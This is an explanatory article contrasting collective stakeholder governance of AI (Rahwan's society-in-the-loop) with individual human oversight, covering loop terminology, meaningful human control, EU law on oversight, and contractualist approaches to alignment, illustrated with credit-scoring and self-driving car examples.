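# Collective stakeholder governance of AI systems and individual human oversight

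## What the two kinds of oversight are

Oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means checking what the system does and being able to change it. In individual human oversight, a person or small team supervises the system while it runs and can correct, override or stop it. In collective stakeholder governance, stakeholders agree on the system's goals and limits, and someone then checks that the system and its operator keep to the agreement. A stakeholder is anyone whose interests the system affects, including people who neither own nor use it. Engineers worked out individual oversight for power stations, vehicles and robots well before modern AI, while collective governance borrows from political philosophy.

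Iyad Rahwan's *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) contrasts a pilot who supervises an autopilot with an algorithm that controls millions of self-driving cars. The pilot watches the autopilot and takes over if it errs. The pilot may make mistakes too, but everyone with a stake in the flight agrees that the goal is to land safely. With the cars, passengers and pedestrians both want fewer crashes, but how late a car may brake, how much room it leaves a cyclist and when it swerves all shift some risk between the people inside and the people outside. Even a supervisor who watched every car with constant attention could not tell from the cars' behavior which settings are right.

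Economists call the harm to the pedestrian a negative externality, because it falls on someone who had no part in the decision. A carmaker imposes one on pedestrians when it over-protects its passengers, who own the cars or pay to ride in them. Public authorities already handle trade-offs of this sort. A lower speed limit makes trips slower but roads safer, and a limit of zero would prevent all road accidents but also end driving, so regulators adjust the limit until the public finds it acceptable. Rahwan worries that the equivalent setting in a car's software is much harder to find, because it is spread across many design choices and may change as the system learns from experience, in ways its programmers never intended.

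### In the loop, on the loop, over the loop

The phrase "human in the loop" comes from supervisory control, the branch of engineering that studies people who run machines through computers. A control loop is the cycle in which a device measures something, acts on it and measures again, as a thermostat does. In the 1992 definition that Rahwan quotes, the engineer Thomas Sheridan described a computer that closes that loop by itself while one or more human operators program it from time to time and receive information from it continually. An overview from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) splits the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring the automation, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary and learning from experience. The early settings were physical, such as the process plants, vehicles and robot arms covered in a National Academies chapter adapted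 from Sheridan's 1982 work. In a power station or an oil refinery, according to the chapter, most of the plant may take many minutes or hours to respond to a control action, so an operator there has time to think.

Machine-learning researchers later extended the phrase to people who label training data, or who teach a filter by marking email as spam. Because the phrase now covers so much, a more useful test is what happens if the person does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases its definitions on this test. When a person is *in the loop*, the system can produce no effective output without them. For example, a bank's program may recommend a loan, but no money moves until an officer signs. When a person is *on the loop*, the system acts by default, and the person can prevent, change or override what it does. An older scale of automation levels, which Sheridan helped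 to devise, treats this difference as one step like any other. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.

Baum and Laux argue that holding either position does not in itself make someone an overseer. For example, an officer whose signature is required for every loan may sign mechanically, without overseeing anything. They reserve "human oversight" for people whom an organisation has prepared for the task and who can monitor and intervene to reduce risk substantially. They read Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, the same way.

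A person *over the loop* sets the system's objectives and reviews its results, but does not attend to individual decisions. Baum and Laux describe a similar role, "anticipatory" oversight, in which a person sets the limits of permissible behaviour in advance and revises them after inspecting how the system has behaved. All of these positions can exist in one vehicle. A driver who must confirm each lane change is in the loop for lane changes, but on the loop for the route, which the car picks and the driver can override. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a person who can adjust the braking thresholds, perhaps within legal limits, still shapes it in advance.

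Usage varies between fields. In *Principles into Practice*, a text on military AI, a human over the loop has strategic oversight without detailed control, and may also have less information to act on when intervening. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI use "human-in-command" alongside in and on the loop. Arms-control campaigners needed strict definitions. In 2012, Human Rights Watch defined human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force only on a human command, a definition DiNapoli (2026) still quotes in *The End of the Loop*. The 2012 report also classed a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively absent.

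AI agents are programs that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser. Their developers design them to ask users for approval as they work, which makes the distinction between user and overseer less clear, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes. Which errors a person can catch depends on what the agent asks them to approve. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later step, while an operator who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

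Rahwan uses "human-in-the-loop" broadly. His example of a pilot would be "on the loop" in Baum and Laux's terms, and the timescales in his examples range from moments for a drone operator to years for programmers developing a car. "Individual human oversight" covers all of these cases.

### The social contract and Rahwan's formula

Political philosophers use the idea of a social contract to explain why a government may rightfully demand obedience. They argue that its subjects have agreed to it, or would agree if they thought it through, because each of them does better under common rules that someone enforces. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), gave the sovereign enormous power. Later writers, from John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau to John Rawls in the twentieth century, reworked the terms. In the modern version, the ruler should carry out the general will of the people and answer for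 violations of their basic rights. Nobody signed this contract, but some parts of it are explicit, like the commercial agreements that courts enforce, and others are norms that people enforce on one another through social pressure.

The consent can be real or imagined, which matters when an engineer tries to use the idea. Rahwan cites Derek Leben's proposal to program self-driving cars with the choice that people would make from behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they were the passenger or the pedestrian in the crash. Leben expects them to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An engineer could work that out alone, without any bargaining between actual passengers and pedestrians. Rahwan treats both imagined consent and actual bargaining as possible routes, though his definition refers to negotiation.

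He condensed that definition into the equation "SITL = HITL + Social Contract," where SITL stands for society-in-the-loop and HITL for human-in-the-loop. Society-in-the-loop combines human control of an AI system, mechanisms for stakeholders to negotiate the values it should follow, and monitoring of whether it complies. The negotiation produces an *algorithmic social contract*, which specifies which rights the system must respect, how it should trade one value against another (security against privacy, for example), and which groups benefit and which lose out.

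Rahwan first published the idea as an essay on Medium on 12 August 2016. The article version, *Society-in-the-loop*, appeared online in *Ethics and Information Technology* on 17 August 2017 and in the journal's 2018 volume. In the extract of the essay that the P2P Foundation reposted as *Algorithmic Social Contract = Social contract between humans and governance algorithms*, Rahwan wrote of embedding "the judgment of society" in algorithms, whereas the article refers to society's values. He gave no reason for the change, but the later wording is easier to defend, because the public can hardly judge each output of a fast system, but people can write values into rules beforehand.

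| | Individual human oversight | Society-in-the-loop |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An operator, a reviewer or a small team | The groups that the system affects, directly or through representatives |
| What they decide | Mostly single outputs: whether to approve, correct, override or stop | The rules behind the outputs: rights, trade-offs, who gains and who pays |
| Time-scale | Often seconds or minutes; longer for periodic reviews | Closer to that of public feedback on legislation |
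| What counts as failure | The system errs and nobody catches it | The system breaks the agreed terms, or the terms ignore people whom it harms |
| Who answers for harm | The operator, or further back the programmers | Whoever runs the system, if it breaches the terms; the terms allot the remaining costs |

Rahwan is least definite about the last row. He wants a human in the loop partly so that someone bears the consequences of a mistake, and he names drone operators and programmers as candidates. For society-in-the-loop, he asks the parties to settle in advance who bears which costs, but he does not say whom a pedestrian could sue if a car hit her while complying with every agreed term. The row on what they decide also needs a qualification, because a person over the loop writes rules too. A chief engineer who sets the braking thresholds for a fleet decides the same question that passengers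 and pedestrians would negotiate, but does so without them.

Society-in-the-loop combines human oversight with a social contract, so it still needs individual overseers. Even if a society agrees on how self-driving cars should treat pedestrians, someone still has to catch the car that misbehaves. The dispute is over how much individual oversight can settle alone. Rahwan thinks it suffices for systems of narrow impact that serve "uncontested and common goals", and he argues for adding a social contract where those conditions fail.

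A single system can need both kinds of oversight. Military drones fall on both sides of Rahwan's distinction, because an operator should catch the civilian whom the vision software mistakes for a combatant, while society has to agree on what degree of collateral damage, if any, is acceptable. Credit scoring is similar. A clerk can see from a photograph that the system has an adult applicant's age wrong, but not which of several competing notions of fairness the score should satisfy. It therefore seems better to sort questions than systems. Some questions concern errors that a competent person can recognise, and others concern choices on which competent people disagree because they want different things.

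### Committees, users and opinion polls

Having more people oversee an AI system does not create a social contract. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as the work of "one or more people" and expect it to spread across whole organisations. The European Data Protection Supervisor likewise asks for at least one operator and sets no upper limit in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In the hospital examples in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, a system designer watches for drift (a gradual loss of accuracy that shows only over many cases), and a compliance officer uses patients' reports to order that the developers retrain the model. All of these people hold assigned posts, and they measure the system against existing performance thresholds, legal standards or professional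 norms.

A committee of ten specialists that reviews a bank's loan refusals is still human-in-the-loop control. Rahwan includes such groups when he writes of putting "a human expert, or group of experts" in the loop. The members are chosen because they know about lending, and they apply a standard that the bank or the law has given them. It would be collective governance if borrowers and rejected applicants, or delegates they chose, could rewrite the standard and hold the bank to it, even if fewer than ten people took part.

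Oversight by many individual users is not oversight by society. Millions of users mark emails as spam, and each is a human in the loop of the filter, but they have not agreed on anything with one another. A user who lets an AI agent send a hundred emails approves them on her own behalf. The hundred recipients have no part in that decision, so any nuisance to them is an externality in the economic sense.

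An opinion poll can reach people on every side of a question, but nobody has to act on the result. By 2017 Rahwan and his colleagues had collected over 30 million decisions through the Moral Machine, a website that asks the public what a self-driving car should do in a moral dilemma. He offers the findings to help regulators and carmakers, who are free to ignore them. He sees much merit in the journalist Walter Lippmann's warning, from the 1920s, that public opinion "does not reason, investigate, invent, persuade, bargain or settle". But he replies that the public still shapes the values by which experts' work should be judged. A poll is therefore useful as evidence of what pedestrians want from a car. To turn that evidence into a contract, someone has to bargain on the pedestrians' behalf with the passengers and the carmaker, the carmaker has to accept the result, and someone has to check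 the cars afterwards.

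## The case for individual human oversight

An AI system will sometimes misbehave even when people have agreed carefully on how it should behave, and someone then has to notice and correct the error. Supporters of individual oversight want that to be a person who can see the case and change the outcome. Rahwan, whose formula for society-in-the-loop includes such a person, gives them two functions: catching misbehaviour, such as a credit refusal based on a mistyped age, and being accountable for it. Someone who will bear the consequences of a system's mistakes has a reason to prevent them, and the public has a reason to trust the arrangement. Nobody can punish an algorithm, and until someone finds a way to do so, Rahwan finds it hard to think of an alternative to holding a person accountable.

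Naming someone as responsible does not make them meaningfully accountable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If an operator lacked these, holding them responsible may be unfair or even legally impossible. Overseers also seem to notice when their responsibility is only nominal. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

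### Judgment, speed and reasons

Supporters also argue that a human overseer can consider circumstances that an AI system's inputs leave out. A credit model uses only the fields that its designers chose. In those fields, an applicant who stopped work for six months to nurse a dying parent may look the same as one who was out of work because nobody would hire him. A loan officer can ask about the gap and weigh the answer. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) report the hope that people judge single or unusual cases better than AI systems do, and that they take better account of ethical considerations and social norms. They describe these as hopes because research on human oversight has produced mixed results.

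A person who is present can also act at once, while a committee that sets rules has to meet first. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a factory robot who realises that it is milliseconds away from severely injuring a worker and slams the stop button by reflex. They count this as a real decision, although they allow that others might call it an instinctive jolt. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, however, say that someone who merely pushes a button when a light goes on is in the loop but not in control. The two views are compatible, because the factory overseer can see the robot and the worker beside it, whereas the person watching the light doesn't know what it means.

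The remaining claim is that the organisation owes the affected individual an explanation and a hearing. Sterz and colleagues use a definition of accountability as "an obligation to explain and to justify" one's conduct. A rejected borrower can ask an accountable officer why the bank refused her, dispute the answer, produce a payslip and have the officer reconsider. A published lending rule shows how the bank treats people with certain characteristics, but she cannot use it to dispute whether she has them. The applicant may deserve a hearing even if the refusal stands, so this argument does not require the officer to be more accurate than the model. It does require the officer to understand the refusal, because reading out the score does not give her a reason.

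### Meaningful human control

These claims all assume that the person really controls the system, and the phrase "meaningful human control" is an attempt to say what that involves. It comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2015 the campaign organisation Article 36 stated the principle that humans, and not computers and their algorithms, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and therefore morally responsible for them. Many policy-makers and scholars agreed, but none had a theory detailed enough for an engineer to derive a design from it. Human involvement had to be more than nominal and, as *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out, adding a person guarantees little if the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities.

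Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their theory on a 1998 account of ordinary moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that account, a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances and is the person's own. An agoraphobic man who knows he should go outside to help someone but cannot leave the house fails the first requirement. A brainwashed man may respond to reasons, but he fails the second requirement because the mechanism is not his own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act, and turn the two requirements into conditions on the system, which they call tracking and tracing.

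*Tracking* means that the system's behaviour changes when the relevant human reasons, or the relevant facts, change. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what a method of forming beliefs would report if the world were different. Let *P* be some fact, such as "there are children at the target". A system tracks *P* if it meets both of these conditions:

- if *P* were false, the system would not report *P*;
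- if *P* were true, the system would report *P*.

An AI system needs to reach the right answer for the right reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A credit model fails in a similar way if a 41-year-old applicant's age is mistyped as 14. It would treat her as a child whatever her real age, because its output depends on the number in the age field.

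The system must track moral reasons as well as facts. If a bank decides that time spent caring for a relative should not count against an applicant, the model's scores should change accordingly. A probabilistic system can meet this requirement without being perfect, as long as it is reliable enough for its purpose.

Under meaningful human control, the reasons a system responds to can be those of designers, programmers, policy-makers or legislators as well as the operator, so long as they are human and relevant. For example, a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules that society sets through its public authorities, and perhaps some unwritten conventions of the road, but not one driver's personal version of them. Meaningful human control is therefore broader than supervision by an individual, and it allows for rules that people have agreed on together.

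Philosophers disagree about whether a system that responds to a person's bad reasons is under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that if a commander deploys a weapon for military advantage, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon is under such control because it responds to her reasons, and she is plainly culpable. They regard control as necessary for a system to be morally good, but not sufficient. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) reports a stricter reading, on which a system must track the reasons that people ought to act on, even if the person in charge acts on others. It also observes that a system can track proximal reasons, those closest to the action, but not distal ones. For example, a model may reject every applicant below the score that a bank officer has set, as instructed, and so defeat the bank's aim of lending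 to people who can repay.

*Tracing* means that someone can follow the system's behaviour back to a person with the right understanding. The usual example is a drunk driver, who may be unable to make decisions when he crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. With an autonomous system, the responsible person may be someone other than the person using it at the time. At least one human involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that tracing becomes harder when several people and subsystems contribute to one outcome.

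The same person has to satisfy both halves of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group satisfies only one half, so nobody is in control. A bank could create the same gap without any ill will. The engineers who sold it a credit model may know that it does badly on applicants with short credit histories, while the officer who signs the refusals may believe that it does equally well on everyone.

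To prevent this, users have a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot should know before take-off how the collision-avoidance system works and when to override it. No pilot can inspect everything, so designers also have a duty to make such checks possible. If designers fail to do so, responsibility may trace back to them.

Supporters of human control disagree about how close to the action the person has to be. Peter Asaro and others insist that an operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack. Mark Roorda replies that commanders keep sufficient control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that commanders can exercise control from a distance, but doubt that existing procedures give them the understanding that their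 tracing condition requires. On their account, having an officer review every loan is one way to control a credit model, but it works well only if the officer knows enough about the model.

### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they identify four conditions a person must meet to achieve it. A loan officer, for example, might review the refusals that a credit model recommends, including one for a woman born in 1991 whose birth year a colleague entered as 2011.

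The officer needs *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She has it if she can correct the date or reverse the refusal, and the bank then acts on her decision. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. An override that head office ignores by default would be another example.

The overseer needs *epistemic access*, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation in which she has to decide. She has to know what data the model used, what it tends to get wrong, what she can do about an error and what will happen if she does it, but she does not have to understand every calculation inside the model. In this case the most important information is in the applicant's passport, so the bank has to give her a copy.

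*Self-control* means that the overseer can choose any of the options open to her and carry it out. Boredom or severe lack of sleep can take this away. Sterz and colleagues mention overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which may be so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. A loan officer who has reviewed a hundred correct refusals in a row may lose focus in much the same way.

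Finally, she needs *fitting intentions*. She must want to reduce the risk of a wrongful refusal while giving suitable weight to other interests, including the bank's. Sterz and colleagues give the extreme case of a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Ordinary incentives can also undermine fitting intentions. If the officer must write a report each time she overrules the model but not when she agrees with it, she may let a doubtful refusal stand.

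On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets all four conditions. The first three are also the conditions for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues write "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions." This connects the two functions that Rahwan separates, because whatever makes the officer able to catch the error also makes it fair to hold her to account for missing it. A bank that withholds the passport undermines both her ability to catch the error and the fairness of holding her to account. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough for a given job.

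To help meet these conditions, the officer could read the file and form her own view before she sees the model's recommendation, because a number seen early tends to draw later judgments towards it. The bank could also train her on files with deliberate errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that the people who design the screens and the job itself may be unable to stop someone with bad intentions, but could make good intentions more likely by making the work motivating and satisfying.

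*Keeping an Eye on AI*, the 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues, defines oversight more broadly, as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Their oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Sterz and colleagues' conditions describe the overseer, so the bank can check most of them before she starts work. To apply Gaube and colleagues' measure, the bank needs to find out afterwards how many wrongful refusals she prevented and how many good decisions she spoiled.

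The framework divides the human overseer's work into a cycle of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and lists what each part requires to succeed.

| Precondition | For the officer with the mistyped date |
|---|---|
| Information is available | The recorded date and the passport appear in the same file |
| She detects it | She notices that the two dates differ, among everything else on the screen |
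| She interprets it correctly | She takes the difference for a typing error, and not for fraud |
| She is capable of acting | She has permission to change the record, knows how, and is willing to |
| The intervention is feasible | She can correct the date and run the model again in time, at a cost the bank accepts |

The bank must also decide how much to expect of her. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding levels. At the lowest, *handover*, she takes over when the model fails or reaches the limit of its competence. *Error detection* requires her to recognise an inadequate output and decide whether to override it, as she must with the mistyped date. *Synergy* requires her to intervene on wrong outputs and trust good ones well enough that she and the model together do better than either alone.

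Adding a second reviewer can create a risk that each will leave responsibility to the other. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk for two designated overseers when they applied their framework to a case of AI in hiring. If the bank employs two officers, it needs to say which of them checks the date. It also needs a way for either officer to tell the developers that the form accepts a child as a loan applicant, since correcting one file doesn't fix the form for later applicants.

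### What European law requires

European law gives people a right to human involvement in some decisions, and separately requires companies to make certain AI systems so that people can oversee them. As adopted in 2016, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to be free from decisions that a computer makes alone, for example by profiling them, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way.

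The right has three exceptions. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Even under an exception, the organisation may not base the decision on specially protected data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, unless suitable safeguards are in place and either the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest.

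Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a bank refuses a loan using the model alone, the refusal must fall under one of the exceptions. If an officer genuinely makes the decision with the model's help, Article 22 does not apply, and the applicant loses the right to contest that comes with it. The law therefore relies on the officer's review being genuine in the same cases where it removes the applicant's protection.

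Article 14 of the EU's AI Act approaches the problem from the side of the system. It obliges providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems or have them developed, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

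- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what the system produces;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
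- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For some biometric identification, the wording reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX forbids deployers from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

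Sterz and colleagues find that Article 14 covers most of their own conditions. The power to override or stop a system corresponds to causal power and self-control, and the requirements to understand and interpret it correspond to epistemic access. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent, because the law deals with what people do more than with why they do it. Sterz and colleagues also point out that the article's list of abilities mentions the system's output but omits its input. If an applicant's date of birth were mistyped, a loan officer could correctly interpret the model's output as the refusal of an applicant recorded as a child, and still fail to help the adult in front of her.

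Banks do not yet have to comply with any of these duties for high-risk systems. *Article 14* belongs to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed that part. Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing the creditworthiness of individuals;
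- 2 August 2028 for AI systems that fall under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those for medical devices.

The Omnibus lists delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision among its reasons. Older systems may remain exempt for longer, because a credit model already on the market when the duties begin to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank that does not significantly change its old model could therefore keep using it after December 2027 without any duty under Article 14, although Article 22 of the GDPR continues to apply.

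### The mistyped age

Suppose that borrowers, rejected applicants and the bank have negotiated every term of a credit model, including which data it may use, which notion of fairness it must satisfy and how many mistakes are tolerable. Then someone enters an applicant's birth year as 2011 instead of 1991. The agreement bars loans to children, so the model follows it by rejecting the applicant. An auditor who samples a thousand refusals may find the number of mistakes within the limit and correctly report that the bank has kept to the agreement, even though this applicant was wrongly denied a loan.

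Rahwan uses the mistyped age to show what a human in the loop is for, and his formula is consistent with the example because it keeps that human. The example counts against letting an agreement replace the reviewer. It would also count against relying only on a public agency to examine an algorithm before use, a step Ben Green proposes, because the agency finishes its examination before this applicant applies. Rules, audits and approvals deal with kinds of cases. Even the long-term monitoring that Gaube and colleagues recommend, which looks at data from many decisions over days or weeks, serves mainly to prevent future harm.

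The parties to an agreement could require the software to reject implausible dates. That would catch a birth year that made a mortgage applicant a child, but not 2001 typed instead of 1991, which is plausible and might still lose the applicant the loan by making her long employment record look false. Automatic checks find only the errors that somebody anticipated. The parties could do better by also giving every rejected applicant a right of appeal, but a person would then have to open her file, compare the date with her passport and correct it.

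## The case for negotiated agreements among those affected

A loan officer can correct a mistyped birth year by checking a passport, because everyone involved wants the file to show the right year. An engineer has no such record to consult when deciding how a self-driving car should divide risk between its passengers and the pedestrians around it. Rahwan argues that the people who bear such risks have to agree on the division, so that an overseer has something to enforce.

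Imagine a company that plans to replace all the ordinary cars in a city with self-driving ones. It can program them with one of three settings, and every car must use the same one so that pedestrians know what to expect. Passengers and pedestrians are equally numerous. The settings would cause these deaths each year:

| Setting | Passengers | Pedestrians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40 | 50 |
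| B | 28 | 28 | 56 |
| C | 40 | 15 | 55 |

No setting is worse than another for both groups, so the engineers cannot dismiss any of them as a mistake. Someone who wants the fewest deaths would pick A. Someone who wants to protect the worse-off group would pick B, because it limits deaths in either group to 28. Pedestrians who think only of their own safety would pick C.

### Why the operator cannot choose

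Rahwan's argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some AI systems affect many groups of people at once.
2. These groups disagree about what the system should do, because their values or their interests conflict.
3. An operator can make the system pursue a goal, but has no standing to choose among goals that other people contest.
4. Therefore, the people affected have to agree on how to trade one value against another, and on who gains and who pays.

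A system with wide reach creates the problem only when the people it affects disagree. Autopilots fly millions of people without raising it, because all of them want to land safely. The disagreement may be about values, such as how much privacy to give up for security, or about interests. A passenger and a pedestrian may both value human life above all else and still disagree over settings A and C, because each wants to live.

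The premise about standing concerns who has the authority to decide. A safety engineer may know far better than any pedestrian what setting A does, but knowing that it kills 40 pedestrians and 10 passengers does not give her the right to choose it. In Rahwan's view, experts can influence society's values by supplying facts, but cannot dictate those values. He compares society-in-the-loop to the relation between a government and its citizens, and quotes the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who call algorithmic decision-makers "sovereign over important aspects of individual lives". Citizens leave the details of legislation to people they can vote out, but pedestrians have no such power over the engineers who program a fleet.

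Even if all this is right, it does not quite follow that passengers and pedestrians must negotiate an agreement. An elected city council might have the standing that the operator lacks, and could impose A or B without any negotiation. Rahwan's idea of agreement is broad enough to include this, because he counts voting, opinion polls, civil society and the media among the channels through which citizens tell a government what they expect. His argument is therefore better at showing that the operator should not choose alone than at showing who should choose instead. Anyone who wants the affected people to choose for themselves must also say who those people are, and how to combine their votes while avoiding the paradoxes that social choice theorists have found.

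### From values to working terms

Tim O'Reilly, who coined the term "algorithmic regulation" for government driven by data, listed four things it needs: a deep understanding of the desired outcome, real-time measurement of whether it is happening, rules that adjust to new data, and a periodic check on those rules. Rahwan accepts the list but points out that identifying and negotiating the outcome is also hard. With that added, the work has roughly six steps: articulating values, measuring externalities, negotiating, writing terms that engineers can implement, monitoring, and revising.

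Values are hard to articulate partly because of what Rahwan sees as a cultural divide. Lawyers and ethicists are good at spotting violated rights but cannot always state their expectations in a form engineers can use. If they demand that cars "respect pedestrians", for example, a programmer still doesn't know how much room to leave. Survey designers can also ask the wrong question. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that can reproduce copyrighted short stories. Most might say yes, but some of them might still think the model should not do it. Similarly, a survey of which car people would like to ride in does not show which setting they think every car should have.

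The parties then need to know how much harm each option would cause them. Without figures for the three settings, the pedestrians might not know that C would save 25 of them compared with A. Such figures are hard to produce for a real system, because the harm may come at the end of a long chain of causes or from code that nobody can interpret.

Rahwan describes two sets of tools for the negotiation itself. These are computational social choice, which uses algorithms to combine people's preferences or divide resources among them, and social contract theory, the source of Leben's proposal for self-driving cars. Developers have made limited use of either to settle open conflicts. According to *Negotiative Alignment* (2025), methods for accommodating many viewpoints usually stop short of active negotiation between groups that disagree. The paper also finds that models based on game theory, the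 mathematics of strategic choice, typically fix their fairness constraints at the start and do not adjust each group's influence when new disagreements arise.

Once the parties agree, someone has to turn the agreement into software. Holtman (2021), in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, wants stakeholders to know what engineers can already build, so that they make demands engineers can meet. His example is a program that does the job of a company's legal compliance officer. An advertising system lists the advertisements it could show a visitor, and the compliance program uses a description of each one and its context to determine whether showing it would be legal. It removes a gambling advertisement, for instance, if the visitor is a child. The system then shows the most profitable advertisement that remains. Holtman suggests building the compliance program as an expert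 system, a technique popular in the 1980s in which programmers write the rules by hand. Machine-learning researchers consider this unfashionable, but people can read and audit the rules.

Engineers could not write the terms of the fleet agreement directly into such a program, because a car cannot check a braking decision against a limit of 28 pedestrian deaths a year. They would have to translate the limit into rules about speed and distance, and the pedestrians would want evidence that the translation was right. Monitoring would therefore be necessary even if the company acted in good faith. Rahwan wants auditors to judge a system by how it behaves in real conditions, since the source code of a modern learning system reveals little about its behaviour.

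The parties must also be able to reopen the agreement. Holtman warns that stakeholders may soon stop seeing a social contract as legitimate if nobody updates it for new developments or if nobody enforces it. If better sensors allowed a setting that killed only 15 people in each group, passengers and pedestrians would both want to replace B. New technology can also change what people want. Rahwan's example is the smartphone, which proved so useful that people changed how much privacy they expected.

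### Contractualist alignment

AI researchers call a system "aligned" if it reliably acts in accordance with the values of one or more people. When those people disagree, one traditional answer is to add up their preferences and have the system maximise the total. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject this in favour of contractualism, the view that rules are justified if the people subject to them agree to them, or could not reasonably reject them. They want AI systems to follow standards that stakeholders have negotiated for each system's social role.

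The case for adding up preferences rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that each person's preferences are consistent enough to represent with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and that the AI system's are too. It also assumes that people share the same beliefs about the facts, and that whenever everyone prefers one outcome to another, so does the system. The system's utility function *U* must then be a weighted sum of everyone else's:

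*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

The theorem does not determine the weights. If every death in the fleet example counts equally, setting A is best. But suppose the city counts each pedestrian death twice, because pedestrians get no ride in return for the risk. The totals become 90 for A, 84 for B and 70 for C, so C is best. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining a chooser who is equally likely to turn out to be anyone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that any comparison between one person's gain and another's needs a moral justification, which utility theory cannot provide. They accept that some comparisons are easy, such as that one person's severe illness matters more than another's inconvenience from wearing a mask.

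Developers already combine people's preferences without anyone having agreed on how to weight them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people compare pairs of outputs and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a proof that pooling many people's comparisons is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its place in every voter's ranking. If most of the people comparing outputs are insensitive to some form of discrimination, the trained model is likely to be insensitive to it too, even if the people it targets would have objected.

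There is also a political objection to maximising a total. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that any developer with a realistic chance of building an impartially benevolent AI system has an incentive to do so, because developers must raise money and obey the laws of particular countries. They expect an attempt would concentrate enormous power and end up imposing its creators' values.

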